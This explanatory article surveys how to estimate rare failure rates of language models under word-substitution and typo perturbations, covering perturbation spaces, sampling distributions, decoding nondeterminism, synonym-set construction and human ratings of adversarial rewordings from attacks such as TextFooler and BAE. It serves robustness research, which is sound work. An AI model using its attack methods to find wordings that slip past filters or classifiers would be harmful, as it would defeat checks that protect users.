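# Estimating rare failure rates of language models under adversarial input perturbations

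## What a failure rate under perturbation is

A language model is a program that reads a text and produces a response. It is robust to the extent that its responses stay correct when the text changes in ways that should make no difference. For example, a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative may get a review right, but get it wrong after someone replaces "film" with "movie". The changed text is called a perturbation.

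Early research on failures of this kind focused on image classifiers, where the changes were faint alterations of pixels. Most researchers asked whether any change within some limit could fool the model. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, instead asked how probable a failure is when the change is random. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, credit them with the first formal definition of robustness as a probability. The failure rate is the probability that a random change makes the model fail. For a good model it can be one in a million or one in a billion, which is far too low for ordinary testing to detect.

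### The space of rewordings

A pixel value can shift by any small amount, but text changes by whole words, so the set of changed texts is finite and one can write down its size. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) starts from the positions in a text $x$ where a word can be replaced. Each position has a substitution set, which contains the words allowed there, including the original. For "film", the set might be film, movie, picture, feature, flick and production. The perturbation space $\Omega(x)$ contains every text made by picking one word from each set, so its size is the product of the sizes of the sets. Usually at most $r$ words may differ from the original, and $\Omega_r(x)$ is the part of the space within that limit.

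Ideally, every text in the space is an admissible perturbation, one that leaves the correct answer unchanged. Whether swapping in words from a list of synonyms meets this condition has to be tested, because synonyms such as "flick" and "film" don't mean quite the same thing.

Now take a sentence with 20 replaceable words and six options at each, the original and five alternatives. The space has $6^{20}$ texts, about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$. A computer that ran the model on a million of them every second would need 116 years to finish. These sizes are close to the ones in real experiments: the single-sentence film reviews that Yang and colleagues used average 20 words, and they kept the five best synonyms for each position. (A real sentence also has words like "the" that nobody would replace, so its space is smaller.)

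They also let at most 25% of the words change, which here means five. To count the texts within that limit, choose which $k$ positions change, then one of five alternatives at each:

$$|\Omega_5(x)| = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \binom{20}{k}\, 5^k = 51{,}625{,}476$$

That space is much smaller, but it still contains many texts to run through a big model for one sentence.

### From failures to a rate

The model gives the answer $f(x')$ to a text $x'$, and the right answer is $y$. The failure indicator $F(x')$ equals 1 if $f(x') \neq y$, and 0 otherwise.

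Definitions of failure differ, and the difference can matter a lot. Yang and colleagues define a failure as a wrong answer. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025), an overview of the field, instead counts any answer that differs from the model's answer to the original text. The two definitions agree when the model gets the original right, but can give opposite results when it doesn't. For example, a model that misjudges a review and gives the same wrong answer for every rewording has a failure rate of 1 under the first definition and 0 under the second. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses a more general definition, in which the indicator can be any exactly specified yes-or-no property of the output. Its examples range from "the next word is this one" to "a second model, asked to check this code, reports a bug".

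The remaining ingredient is the perturbation distribution $D_x$, which assigns each text in the space its probability of selection. The failure rate is the expected value of the indicator under that distribution:

$$p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D_x}\big[F(x')\big] = \sum_{x' \in \Omega_r(x)} D_x(x')\, F(x')$$

The failure rate $p$ is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts on which the model fails. If all texts are equally probable, $p$ is the number of failing texts divided by the total number of texts. Yang and colleagues use this uniform version but report $1-p$, the share of texts that the model gets right. Finding the exact value of $p$ in the uniform version is a counting problem that is hard in general.

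### The same failures, very different rates

The distribution in that formula matters as much as the set of texts. For example, there are two ways to draw a rewording of the 20-word sentence with at most five changes. One is to draw uniformly from all 51,625,476 texts. The other is to draw the number of changes first, from 0 to 5 with equal probability, and then draw uniformly from the texts with that many changes.

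| Words changed | Number of texts | Share of uniform draws | Share when the number comes first | Probability of one particular text when the number comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.000002% | 16.7% | 1 in 6 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.0002% | 16.7% | 1 in 600 |
| 2 | 4,750 | 0.009% | 16.7% | 1 in 28,500 |
| 3 | 142,500 | 0.28% | 16.7% | 1 in 855,000 |
| 4 | 3,028,125 | 5.9% | 16.7% | 1 in 18,168,750 |
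| 5 | 48,450,000 | 93.8% | 16.7% | 1 in 290,700,000 |

A uniform draw nearly always picks a text with exactly five changes, because there are so many of them. Suppose the model fails only when a single word is changed in one particular way, say "film" to "movie". Under uniform draws, its failure rate is about 1 in 52 million. If the number of changes is drawn first, the rate is 1 in 600. The two rates differ by a factor of 86,000, even though the model, the sentence, the substitution sets and the failing text are the same.

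The choice of sampling method can reverse a comparison between models. If a second model handles every single-word change but fails on 1,000 of the five-word changes, its failure rate under uniform sampling is 1,000 times the first model's. When we draw the number of changes first, its failure rate is instead about 1/480 of the first model's.

Neither distribution is really right. A person who rewords a sentence probably changes a word or two, which favors drawing the number of changes first, but the same person would also write "movie" far more often than "production", and neither scheme accounts for that. Wang and colleagues observe that the true distribution is rarely known in practice, and that the uniform and bell-curve distributions common in the literature are only illustrations. Published work on text doesn't share one convention. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*,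 pick positions at random, swap in words that lie close to the original in a numerical map of word meanings, and generate up to 1,000 variants of each sentence. Their procedure and Yang and colleagues' uniform draws therefore measure different failure rates, even for the same model and sentence.

One cautious response is to assume the least favourable distribution. Wang and colleagues prove that, if the distribution is unrestricted, the least favourable one puts all its probability on a failing text whenever one exists. The failure rate is then 1, and the measure shows only whether any failure exists. Their remedy, which they tested on image classifiers, is to search for the worst case within a restricted family of distributions. Webb and colleagues mention the alternative of giving extra weight to inputs where a failure would do more damage. That is reasonable for some purposes, but the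 result measures harm rather than how often the model fails.

### Whether, how often here, how often overall

The oldest question about robustness is whether the model fails on any text in $\Omega_r(x)$. An attack searches for at least one failing perturbation. Finding one answers the question, but an attack that finds none leaves it open until someone proves that none exists.

The local failure rate $p(x)$ measures how common failures are around one text. It can be tiny even where attacks nearly always succeed, because an attack needs only one failing text among 52 million. In a finite space, proving that the rate is low enough also proves that no failing text exists. In the running example, the rate would have to be below 1 in 51,625,476, which is the smallest uniform rate above zero. Continuous inputs such as images have no smallest nonzero rate.

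Then there is the rate across many texts. If $G$ is the distribution from which the original texts come, the global failure rate is the average of the local ones:

$$\bar{p} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}\big[p(x)\big]$$

Zhao connects this average to the operational profile, a software engineering term for the mix of inputs a system receives in actual use. The global rate thus depends on two distributions, one over original inputs and one over their rewordings, and either can be wrong.

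An average also doesn't show how the failures are spread across reviews. A global rate of one in a million could mean that every review fails on one in a million of its rewordings, or that one review in a million fails on all of its rewordings and the rest never fail. Testing a few reviews would almost certainly miss the second pattern, however many rewordings of each are tried, because the failing review would not be among them.

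### Logits and decoding

So far the model has been a function that returns one answer per text. To see when that is accurate, one has to look at how a response comes about. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a plain account. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, it computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

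$$P(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. The decoder then selects a token and adds it to the text, and the whole computation repeats for the next token.

Argmax decoding (also called greedy or temperature-zero decoding) always takes the token with the highest logit. Sampled decoding draws a token according to the probabilities. Suppose the review model can answer only "positive" or "negative", and for a favourable review their logits are 3 and 1. Argmax decoding returns "positive" every time. Sampled decoding returns "negative" in 12% of runs at temperature 1 and in about 2% at temperature 0.5.

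Logits also show how close a model came to failing, which the indicator $F$ does not. For a task with one-token answers, define the score of a text as the highest logit among the wrong answers minus the logit of the right one:

$$s(x') = \max_{j \neq y} z_j(x') - z_y(x')$$

Webb and colleagues use this form and count a failure whenever $s(x') \geq 0$. The review above has a score of −2. If a rewording has a score of −0.1, the model's answer is still correct under argmax decoding, but the score is much closer to the failure threshold, which is useful to know when failures are too rare to observe.

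### Chance in the input and chance in the output

Under argmax decoding a given text either fails or doesn't. All the chance in the failure rate comes from the draw of the text, and Wu and Hilton chose temperature zero for their experiments with the consequence that their models are deterministic. Under sampled decoding the same text can fail on Monday and pass on Tuesday. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, accordingly treat a language model as a map from an input to a probability distribution over outputs. The indicator $F(x')$ then gives way to a probability of failure $h(x')$ somewhere between 0 and 1, and the failure rate becomes an average over both kinds of chance:

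$$p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D_x}\big[h(x')\big]$$

Different situations can produce the same failure rate. If $p = 10^{-6}$, one wording in a million may fail every time, so repeating the prompt doesn't help but rephrasing it does. Or every wording may fail once in a million responses, so the choice of wording makes no difference. Only the first case is strictly a weakness to perturbations.

A common test asks the model a question once, rewords it, asks once more and compares the answers. Rauba and colleagues point out that a difference may be due to sampling chance alone. With the logits of 3 and 1 above, the two answers will differ in 21% of such tests even if the rewording leaves the logits unchanged. To separate the effect of the wording from chance, one has to sample repeated responses to both versions.

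A model that samples its tokens can still be treated, formally, as deterministic. Computers draw tokens with a pseudo-random number generator, and Hydari and Iqbal note that the output is a deterministic function once the generator's internal state, the model, the input, the decoding settings and the numerical environment are all fixed. One can therefore treat the generator's state as part of the input. The mathematics of a single expected value still applies, but over the larger space of inputs and generator states.

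The condition about the numerical environment matters because argmax decoding is not always repeatable on real hardware. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a long sum affects its last digits, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy? (2026)* explains that this order depends on which other requests a server is processing at the same time. If the top two logits are nearly equal, the last digits determine which token the model outputs. In an experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models (2026)*, one prompt to the open model Qwen3-8B produced the usual response in batches of 32 and 128, but in a batch of eight copies the response differed from the 58th token onwards.

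Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect on whole benchmarks, using argmax decoding on 12 combinations of graphics processor, processor count and batch size. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups when the arithmetic used a coarse 16-bit format. The variation vanished with 32-bit arithmetic. Long chains of reasoning are especially vulnerable because an early error carries forward. A one-token verdict on a film review is much less vulnerable, but rounding can still change the verdict on texts with scores near zero. If a model's rare failures are among those texts, its measured failure rate could depend on the machine.

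### Why one in a million matters

A rate of one in a million sounds like something to be content with. Whether it is depends on how often the model runs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, contrast evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions of queries a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means about 1,000 failures daily. (This assumes that the queries resemble the texts on which the rate was defined, which is the question of the distribution all over again.)

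For failures so serious that even one is too many, the relevant quantity is the probability of at least one. If query $i$ has its own probability $p_i$ of a bad response, Jones and colleagues give the aggregate risk over $n$ queries, with one response to each, as

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

If every $p_i$ is one in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of producing at least one failure, while a million queries have a 63% chance. The model can therefore pass its test without a failure and then fail within the first hours of use, even if neither the model nor the kind of query changes. In practice the $p_i$ are far from equal, and Jones and colleagues find that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest $p_i$.

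Wu and Hilton add a reason that doesn't depend on volume. Inputs that are rare under one distribution can become common under another, because the circumstances of use change or because someone searches for inputs that work. A user who finds the one wording in 52 million that gets past a filter will reuse it instead of drawing wordings at random. The failure rate under the original distribution doesn't predict how often failures will then occur, but a rate above zero means that such a wording exists. Random testing is a poor way to check whether the rate is above zero. Wu and Hilton note that when the failure probability is far below $1/n$, $n$ random trials almost always produce no failures, whether the probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

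## How sets of admissible rewordings are built

The failure rate depends on which words are in the substitution sets. A single 20-word review can have 52 million rewordings, which is too many to check by hand. Researchers therefore use an automatic rule to fill the sets with similar words, and assume that every combination of those words is admissible.

No rule for which rewordings are admissible can be right for every task. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore". This keeps the meaning but may change the correct answer if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that changing "she" to "he" is not a valid test of a model that identifies gender.

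Mistakes in the sets of rewordings matter most when failures are rare. Suppose one rewording in 1,000 changes the correct answer without the experimenter noticing. A perfect model gives the new correct answer, and the experimenter counts it as a failure. The measured failure rate is then one in 1,000 for a model that never fails, so the experimenter can't use these sets to measure a true rate of one in a million.

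### Dictionaries and units of meaning

A thesaurus is the obvious source of synonyms, and many studies use WordNet, a database in which human editors grouped English words by meaning. *Specialising Word Vectors for Lexical Entailment* (2017) combined it with Roget's Thesaurus and got an average of 11.7 synonyms per word, though the number varies a lot between words. Zang and colleagues report that WordNet has no synonyms for many words, such as proper nouns, and few for the rest.

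Zang and colleagues use HowNet to find replacement words. HowNet is a database that describes more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning, called sememes. Each sense of a word has its own sememes. One word can replace another if a sense of the first has the same sememes as a sense of the second. They also require the same part of speech, replace only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and adjust word endings to fit the sentence.

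This produces more candidates than a thesaurus, but 2,000 units probably can't capture every shade of meaning. Ambiguous words are also a problem, because a substitute needs to match only one sense of a word, even if the text uses another. "Film" can mean a thin layer, so "coating" would be allowed as a substitute for it in a film review.

### Word vectors and counter-fitting

A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300, that represents a word as a point in space. Programs such as Word2Vec and GloVe compute these vectors from large collections of text, so that words found in similar contexts end up close together. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The nearest neighbours of the original word form its substitution set.

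Unfortunately, antonyms also occur in similar contexts. A hotel review can call the rooms expensive or inexpensive with hardly any other change to the sentence. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, found both "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the five nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive". They list "west" as the first neighbour of "east".

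Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts vectors that someone has already computed. It starts from a list $S$ of synonym pairs and a list $A$ of antonym pairs, which they took from WordNet and a database of paraphrases. Let $v_i$ be the old vector of word $i$, $v'_i$ the new one, and $d$ the distance between two vectors, defined as 1 minus their cosine. Counter-fitting looks for the new vectors that minimise

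$$\sum_{(u,w)\in A}\max\big(0,\,1-d(v'_u,v'_w)\big)+\sum_{(u,w)\in S}d(v'_u,v'_w)+\sum_i\sum_{j\in N(i)}\max\big(0,\,d(v'_i,v'_j)-d(v_i,v_j)\big)$$

The first sum penalises antonyms whose vectors are less than 90° apart. The second pulls synonyms together. The third keeps each word near its old neighbours $N(i)$, because the original vectors contain a lot of information that isn't in any dictionary. The adjustment takes less than two minutes on a laptop.

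Afterwards, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". Mrkšić and colleagues also tested the vectors on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people ranked by similarity of meaning. GloVe's rank correlation with the human ranking rose from 0.41 to 0.58, still below the average of 0.78 for an individual annotator. Some words with different meanings, such as "dinner" and "breakfast", also stayed too close together. Swapping those two would do little harm in a film review but would change the meaning of a restaurant booking.

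*Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) proposes Attract-Repel as a successor to counter-fitting, on the grounds that counter-fitting moves each word pair without regard to its relation to other words. Several later studies of word substitution still used the counter-fitted vectors.

### Words that fit the context

A word's list of neighbours is the same in every sentence, so a substitute may match the wrong sense of the word. Morris and colleagues found a case where TextFooler, an attack that uses counter-fitted vectors, changed a reviewer's "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike", although the reviewer did not mean a vehicle.

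A masked language model, of which BERT is the best known, is trained to fill in blanks, so it can supply words that fit the context. To get candidates for a position, one hides the word there and takes the model's most probable guesses. These guesses need not share the hidden word's meaning. In "The film was ___", both "good" and "bad" fit. Zang and colleagues object that accepting lower-scoring guesses yields as many candidates as one likes, but that these include antonyms and merely related words.

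A safer approach is to choose candidates by meaning first, then use a language model to remove the ones that don't fit the context. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) took a word's eight nearest neighbours in counter-fitted GloVe vectors, dropped those more than 0.5 away, and kept the four that a language model scored highest in context.

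The 0.5 here is a Euclidean (straight-line) distance, while other studies set limits on the cosine. For vectors of length 1 the two are interchangeable, as Morris and colleagues prove, because

$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2 = 2-2\cos\theta$$

A distance of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a cosine of 0.875, but Morris and colleagues give the attack's threshold as 0.75, which is the result if 0.5 is the squared distance. The two thresholds produce very different sets, so anyone who repeats the experiment should check which one the code uses.

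### Checks on the whole sentence

Two further checks apply to a finished rewording. A sentence encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and the rewording passes if its vector is close enough to the original's. A grammar checker rejects rewordings that introduce errors. Morris and colleagues added the grammar checker LanguageTool to TextFooler. They also raised the minimum cosine similarity to 0.9 between words and 0.98 between sentences, because people often judged that TextFooler's original rewordings changed the meaning.

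LanguageTool has thousands of hand-written rules and catches phrases such as "a grates, lanky flick". It doesn't detect changes in meaning, since comparing someone to a winter's day is as grammatical as comparing them to a summer's day.

Morris and colleagues measured how much each check contributes by removing the checks one at a time and attacking a BERT classifier of short film reviews. With all the checks in place, the attack succeeded on 10.6% of the reviews. It succeeded on 11.6% without the grammar checker, 28.7% without the sentence encoder and 52.9% without the limit on word similarity. The word-similarity limit excludes most of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, though some of the rewordings it excludes probably did change the review's correct label.

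Whole-sentence checks make a failure rate harder to measure. Two substitutions may each pass alone but fail together, so the number of admissible texts is no longer the product of the sizes of the substitution sets. Picking a word independently at each position also no longer gives a uniform draw from the admissible texts, unless one discards every text that fails the check and draws again.

Paraphrasing rewrites the whole sentence instead of drawing replacements from substitution sets. A language model asked to reword "The acting saves a dull film" might return "It's a dull film, but the acting saves it", which no series of one-for-one word swaps could produce. Morris and colleagues cite work from 2018 that generated paraphrases with machine translation systems. Current language models can paraphrase from an instruction alone.

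Nobody can list all the paraphrases of an input, so in practice the perturbation distribution is whatever the paraphrasing model produces. The failure rate therefore depends on that model, its instruction and its temperature. One can still compute the probability of any particular output by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. But if the paraphraser distorts the meaning once in 1,000 times, that error limits the measurement just as a bad synonym would.

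### Three rules and one sentence

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) adapted the rule of Alzantot and colleagues. They kept the eight neighbours and the distance limit but changed the context filter. The new filter keeps a candidate if it lowers the log-probability of the text around it, up to six words on each side, by no more than 5. With natural logarithms, a phrase can become up to 148 times less probable, so the filter removes nonsense but tolerates awkward wording.

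Yang and colleagues start from HowNet synonyms and rank them by the cosine similarity of their word vectors. Levy and colleagues use ordinary Word2Vec neighbours, with no correction for antonyms. They allow only candidates with a similarity above $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon = 0.35$.

| Study | Source of candidates | Candidates kept | Context filter | Words that may change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
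| Jia and colleagues | Counter-fitted vectors | 8 nearest, within a distance limit | Log-probability falls by at most 5 | Any number |
| Yang and colleagues | HowNet | 5 most similar | None | Up to 25% |
| Levy and colleagues | Word2Vec | All with similarity above 0.65 | None | Randomly chosen positions |

Yang and colleagues keep a fixed number of synonyms for each word, five where HowNet supplies that many, even if the fifth is a poor match. A fixed similarity limit avoids this but can leave some words with dozens of substitutes and others with none. Nearly half of the 50,000-word vocabulary used by Jia and colleagues has no substitutes under their rule, so the measurement misses a model's weaknesses on those words.

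To compare the rules of Levy and colleagues and Jia and colleagues, take the sentence "The east side is expensive." Mrkšić and colleagues published the nearest neighbours of both "east" and "expensive", before and after counter-fitting. (Their vectors are GloVe rather than Word2Vec and they list at most five neighbours without similarities, so this shows the kind of set that each rule produces and not its exact contents.)

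| Original word | Neighbours in ordinary vectors | Neighbours in counter-fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |

With the original words included, the ordinary vectors give $6 \times 6 = 36$ texts, and the counter-fitted vectors give $4 \times 6 = 24$, or 20 if the context filter removes "The east side is afford".

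Suppose the model must decide whether the sentence describes somewhere cheap or expensive. In 12 of the 36 texts from ordinary vectors, the adjective is "cheaper" or "inexpensive", which changes the correct answer. A model that gets everything right would still have a measured failure rate of 33%. If the question is instead which side of town the sentence describes, the correct answer changes in 30 of the 36. With the counter-fitted sets, a perfect model has a measured failure rate of zero on both questions, although a stricter task might distinguish "overpriced" from "expensive" because it is a harsher word.

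### Why similarity doesn't chain

Two words can be quite different even if both are similar to a third. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) counts two words as synonyms if the cosine between their counter-fitted vectors is at least 0.8, which allows an angle of about 37 degrees. Two steps of that size in the same direction make 74 degrees, a cosine of 0.28, and three make 111 degrees. Counter-fitting stops pushing antonyms apart at 90 degrees, so three permitted steps could lead from a word to its opposite.

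Jia and colleagues grouped together all words linked by a chain of neighbours. Of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, 19,122 fell into a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

The attack of Alzantot and colleagues changes one word at a time and looks up neighbours of the word currently in the text, so it can replace a replacement. Whether a word is allowed therefore depends on earlier changes. Jia and colleagues object that this makes the space of rewordings hard to define and lets the meaning drift. They instead fix every substitution set from the original sentence and allow one replacement per position. A failure rate needs a fixed space like this, because otherwise it's unclear which rewordings the rate covers.

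Ye and colleagues deliberately use the chains as a source of random noise that steadies a classifier's answers. For each word, they draw a replacement from the $K$ most similar words that a chain connects to it. Accuracy on unaltered film reviews was 88.5% with $K = 20$ and 67.5% with $K = 1{,}000$. This drop is consistent with the more distant words losing the original meaning, though heavier noise of any kind might also have lowered the accuracy.

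Fixing the sets prevents drift at a single position, but changes at different positions can still add up. In one film review that Jia and colleagues reproduce, the writer thought something about the film was "incredible" and couldn't wait "till" the DVD came out. The attack replaced "incredible" with "unthinkable" and "till" with "unless", each taken from the permitted set for that position. A reader might still guess that the review is positive, but its statements have changed.

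Long texts are especially exposed. The median review in that study has $10^{31}$ rewordings. With at most nine options per position, this takes at least 33 replaceable words, and a uniform draw changes about 29 of them or more. Suppose each change has a 99% chance of preserving the correct answer and the changes act independently. The chance that all 29 preserve it is

$$0.99^{29} \approx 0.75$$

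A quarter of the texts would then be inadmissible, even though each substitution looks nearly perfect on its own. With a limit of five changes, as in the 20-word review, the share falls to about 5%, which is still far too high for measuring rare failures. Real changes aren't independent, so these figures only illustrate how quickly small errors accumulate.

### Typos as the easy case

Typing errors avoid most of these difficulties because an alphabet is enough to define the set. Levy and colleagues replace each character of a sentence with every other letter. "The east side is expensive" has 22 letters, so there are $22 \times 25 = 550$ versions with one wrong letter. A computer can test them all, and the share on which the model fails is an exact failure rate. With two wrong letters there are 144,375 versions, which is still manageable for one sentence.

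Even a set that is easy to define isn't necessarily admissible. Morris and colleagues note that a misspelling preserves the meaning only if readers can work out the intended word. They can easily do so in most of the 550 versions, but one wrong letter turns "not good" into "now good", which no reader would recognize as a mistake.

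## What people judge to keep the meaning

Every rule for building substitution sets is a guess about which rewordings keep the correct answer. Several groups of researchers have tested these guesses by asking people to read the reworded texts. People's judgments depend heavily on the texts and on exactly what they are asked. Readers accepted only 3% of one attack's word substitutions when shown them in context, but up to 98% of reworded questions that an automatic filter had already passed.

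### Ratings of meaning

Morris and colleagues examined two attacks on review classifiers, TextFooler and an attack by Alzantot and colleagues. For each combination of attack and dataset, they picked 100 rewordings that had fooled the model and collected ten ratings of each through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Raters saw the original and the rewording side by side, with the differences highlighted, and responded to the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

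Morris and colleagues proposed a pass mark of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's rewordings averaged 3.28 and the other attack's averaged 2.70. Such rewordings can change the meaning. For example, TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just" in a review that called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable". The model's classification then changed from negative to positive, which is a defensible reading of the new sentence.

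They also used ratings to set the stricter similarity limits described in the previous section. Raters judged pairs of words, and the average response reached an acceptable level at a cosine of about 0.9. With that limit in place, raters judged 100 rewordings at each of five sentence-similarity limits from 0.95 to 0.99, and on average they agreed that the meaning survived at 0.98. The stricter attack got much better ratings and rarely succeeded:

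| Texts | Mean rating before | Mean rating after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, object that limits chosen this way also exclude substitutions that raters accept at lower similarities. Some of the drop therefore comes from discarding real failures.

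A mean of 4 is also possible when many of the rewordings are bad. If 80% of the texts score 4.5 and the other 20% score 2.3, the mean is 4.06, the same as for the long film reviews. Such a set would be good enough for comparing attacks but not for measuring a failure rate of one in 10,000. The raters also often disagreed. On average, only about five of the ten chose the most popular of the five options, and tightening the limits raised this to 5.6.

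### Why "similar" gets higher marks

Earlier studies often asked people how similar the two texts were. Morris and colleagues argue that this inflates the ratings, because two texts that share nearly all their words look similar even if they mean different things. Mechanical Turk provides a ready-made form with a scale from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar".

The problem gets worse with longer texts. If someone replaces "hardly" in a 200-word review, the two versions still share 99.5% of their words, so a rater who calls them highly similar is answering the question correctly. The rater may also miss the change, since Hauser and colleagues suspect that people who compare two long documents don't bother with the details. The question and the length both push ratings up, whether or not the answer changed.

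The remedy is to point out the change to annotators and ask about it. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), two linguists saw the altered passages highlighted and chose the version that better preserved the original meaning. The study used human judges because earlier work had found that automatic similarity measures agree poorly with human judgement on adversarial texts. The older wording is still in use, though. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022), five annotators rated whether two sentences "have similar meaning" on a scale from 1 to 4.

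### One substitution at a time

Hauser and colleagues had people judge single word substitutions instead of long texts. They attacked BERT classifiers of news topics and business reviews with four methods. TextFooler takes candidate replacement words from counter-fitted vectors, PWWS takes them from WordNet, and BERT-Attack and BAE take them from a masked language model's predictions. For each method, Mechanical Turk workers judged 100 word pairs on their own and another 100 inside an 11-word fragment of text. The scale ran from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree" that the meaning is preserved.

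| Attack | Mean rating, words alone | Mean rating, in context | Rated above 5 in context | Estimated share of valid attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% | About 4% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% | Slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% | Under 2% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% | About 1% |

PWWS's rating drops by more than a point when raters see the context, probably because WordNet supplied a synonym for the wrong sense of the word. BAE has the worst ratings even though it requires a sentence-encoder similarity of at least 0.936, much stricter than BERT-Attack's 0.2.

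The last column is a calculation. An attack usually changes several words, and Hauser and colleagues call it valid only if every substitution is valid. If $\pi(i)$ is the share of attacks that change $i$ words and $g$ is the share of single substitutions that raters accept, then

$$P(\text{valid attack}) \approx \sum_{i} \pi(i)\, g^{\,i}$$

For TextFooler, $g = 0.24$, so an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance is 5.8% with two words and 1.4% with three. Averaging these chances over the number of words each attack changed gives the main result, that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve the meaning.

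The formula assumes that substitutions are valid or invalid independently of each other, which Hauser and colleagues admit is false. They argue that the assumption makes the attacks look better than they are, since a reader who sees several changes at once is less likely to say that the meaning is unchanged. But valid substitutions may also cluster in certain texts, which would make the attacks look worse than they are. Suppose half of the texts accept 48% of substitutions and the other half accept none. The average is still 24%, but 11.5% of two-word attacks are valid instead of 5.8%. The study doesn't show which effect is larger, so the figures are best taken as rough.

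### A dictionary as the judge

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked for the cause of these poor ratings in the candidate words. Instead of asking human raters, they used software to predict the sense of each original word in its news item, then looked up each candidate in WordNet. If a film review says "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" matches the sense of "recommend" used there, while "urge" is a synonym in another sense.

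| Source of words | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Other form of the same word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet (words that PWWS swapped in) | 20.2% | 75.4% | – | 3.8% | – |
| Counter-fitted vectors (30 nearest) | 0.7% | 3.4% | 0% | 5.2% | 90.7% |
| BERT, word hidden (top 30) | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 96.4% |
| BERT, word visible (top 30) | 0.5% | 1.9% | 0.3% | 4.0% | 93.3% |

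The last column probably makes the three lower methods look worse than they are. WordNet lists few synonyms for many words, so a decent substitute can end up among the 90%, and Chiang and Lee acknowledge that no person checked that group. Thirty candidates is also far more than the five or eight nearest words kept in the failure-rate studies in the previous section, and those nearest words should be better on average. The WordNet row is harder to dismiss, since three quarters of those swaps used a synonym for a sense of the word other than the one the software labeled as intended.

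Automatic checks don't remove many of these words. The similarity of counter-fitted vectors separates synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, but it separates the right sense from the wrong one only a little better than chance. Sentence encoders are worse. When Chiang and Lee swapped in antonyms, sentence similarity fell about as much as it did with synonyms. Even with up to ten random common words swapped in, similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, while attacks typically set the minimum at around 0.85 or lower. Chiang and Lee also broke an average of 4.37 verb forms in each of 1,039 correct sentences, and the grammar checker LanguageTool found an average of 0.97 errors per sentence.

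### The same meaning or the same answer

A perturbation is admissible if the correct answer stays the same, which is a weaker condition than keeping the meaning. One task in the study by Hauser and colleagues was sorting news items by topic. A report that a team won is still sports news if it is changed to say the team lost. A rater can therefore rightly say that the meaning has changed even though the correct label hasn't, so the 96% to 99% can't be read as the share of attacks that changed the correct label.

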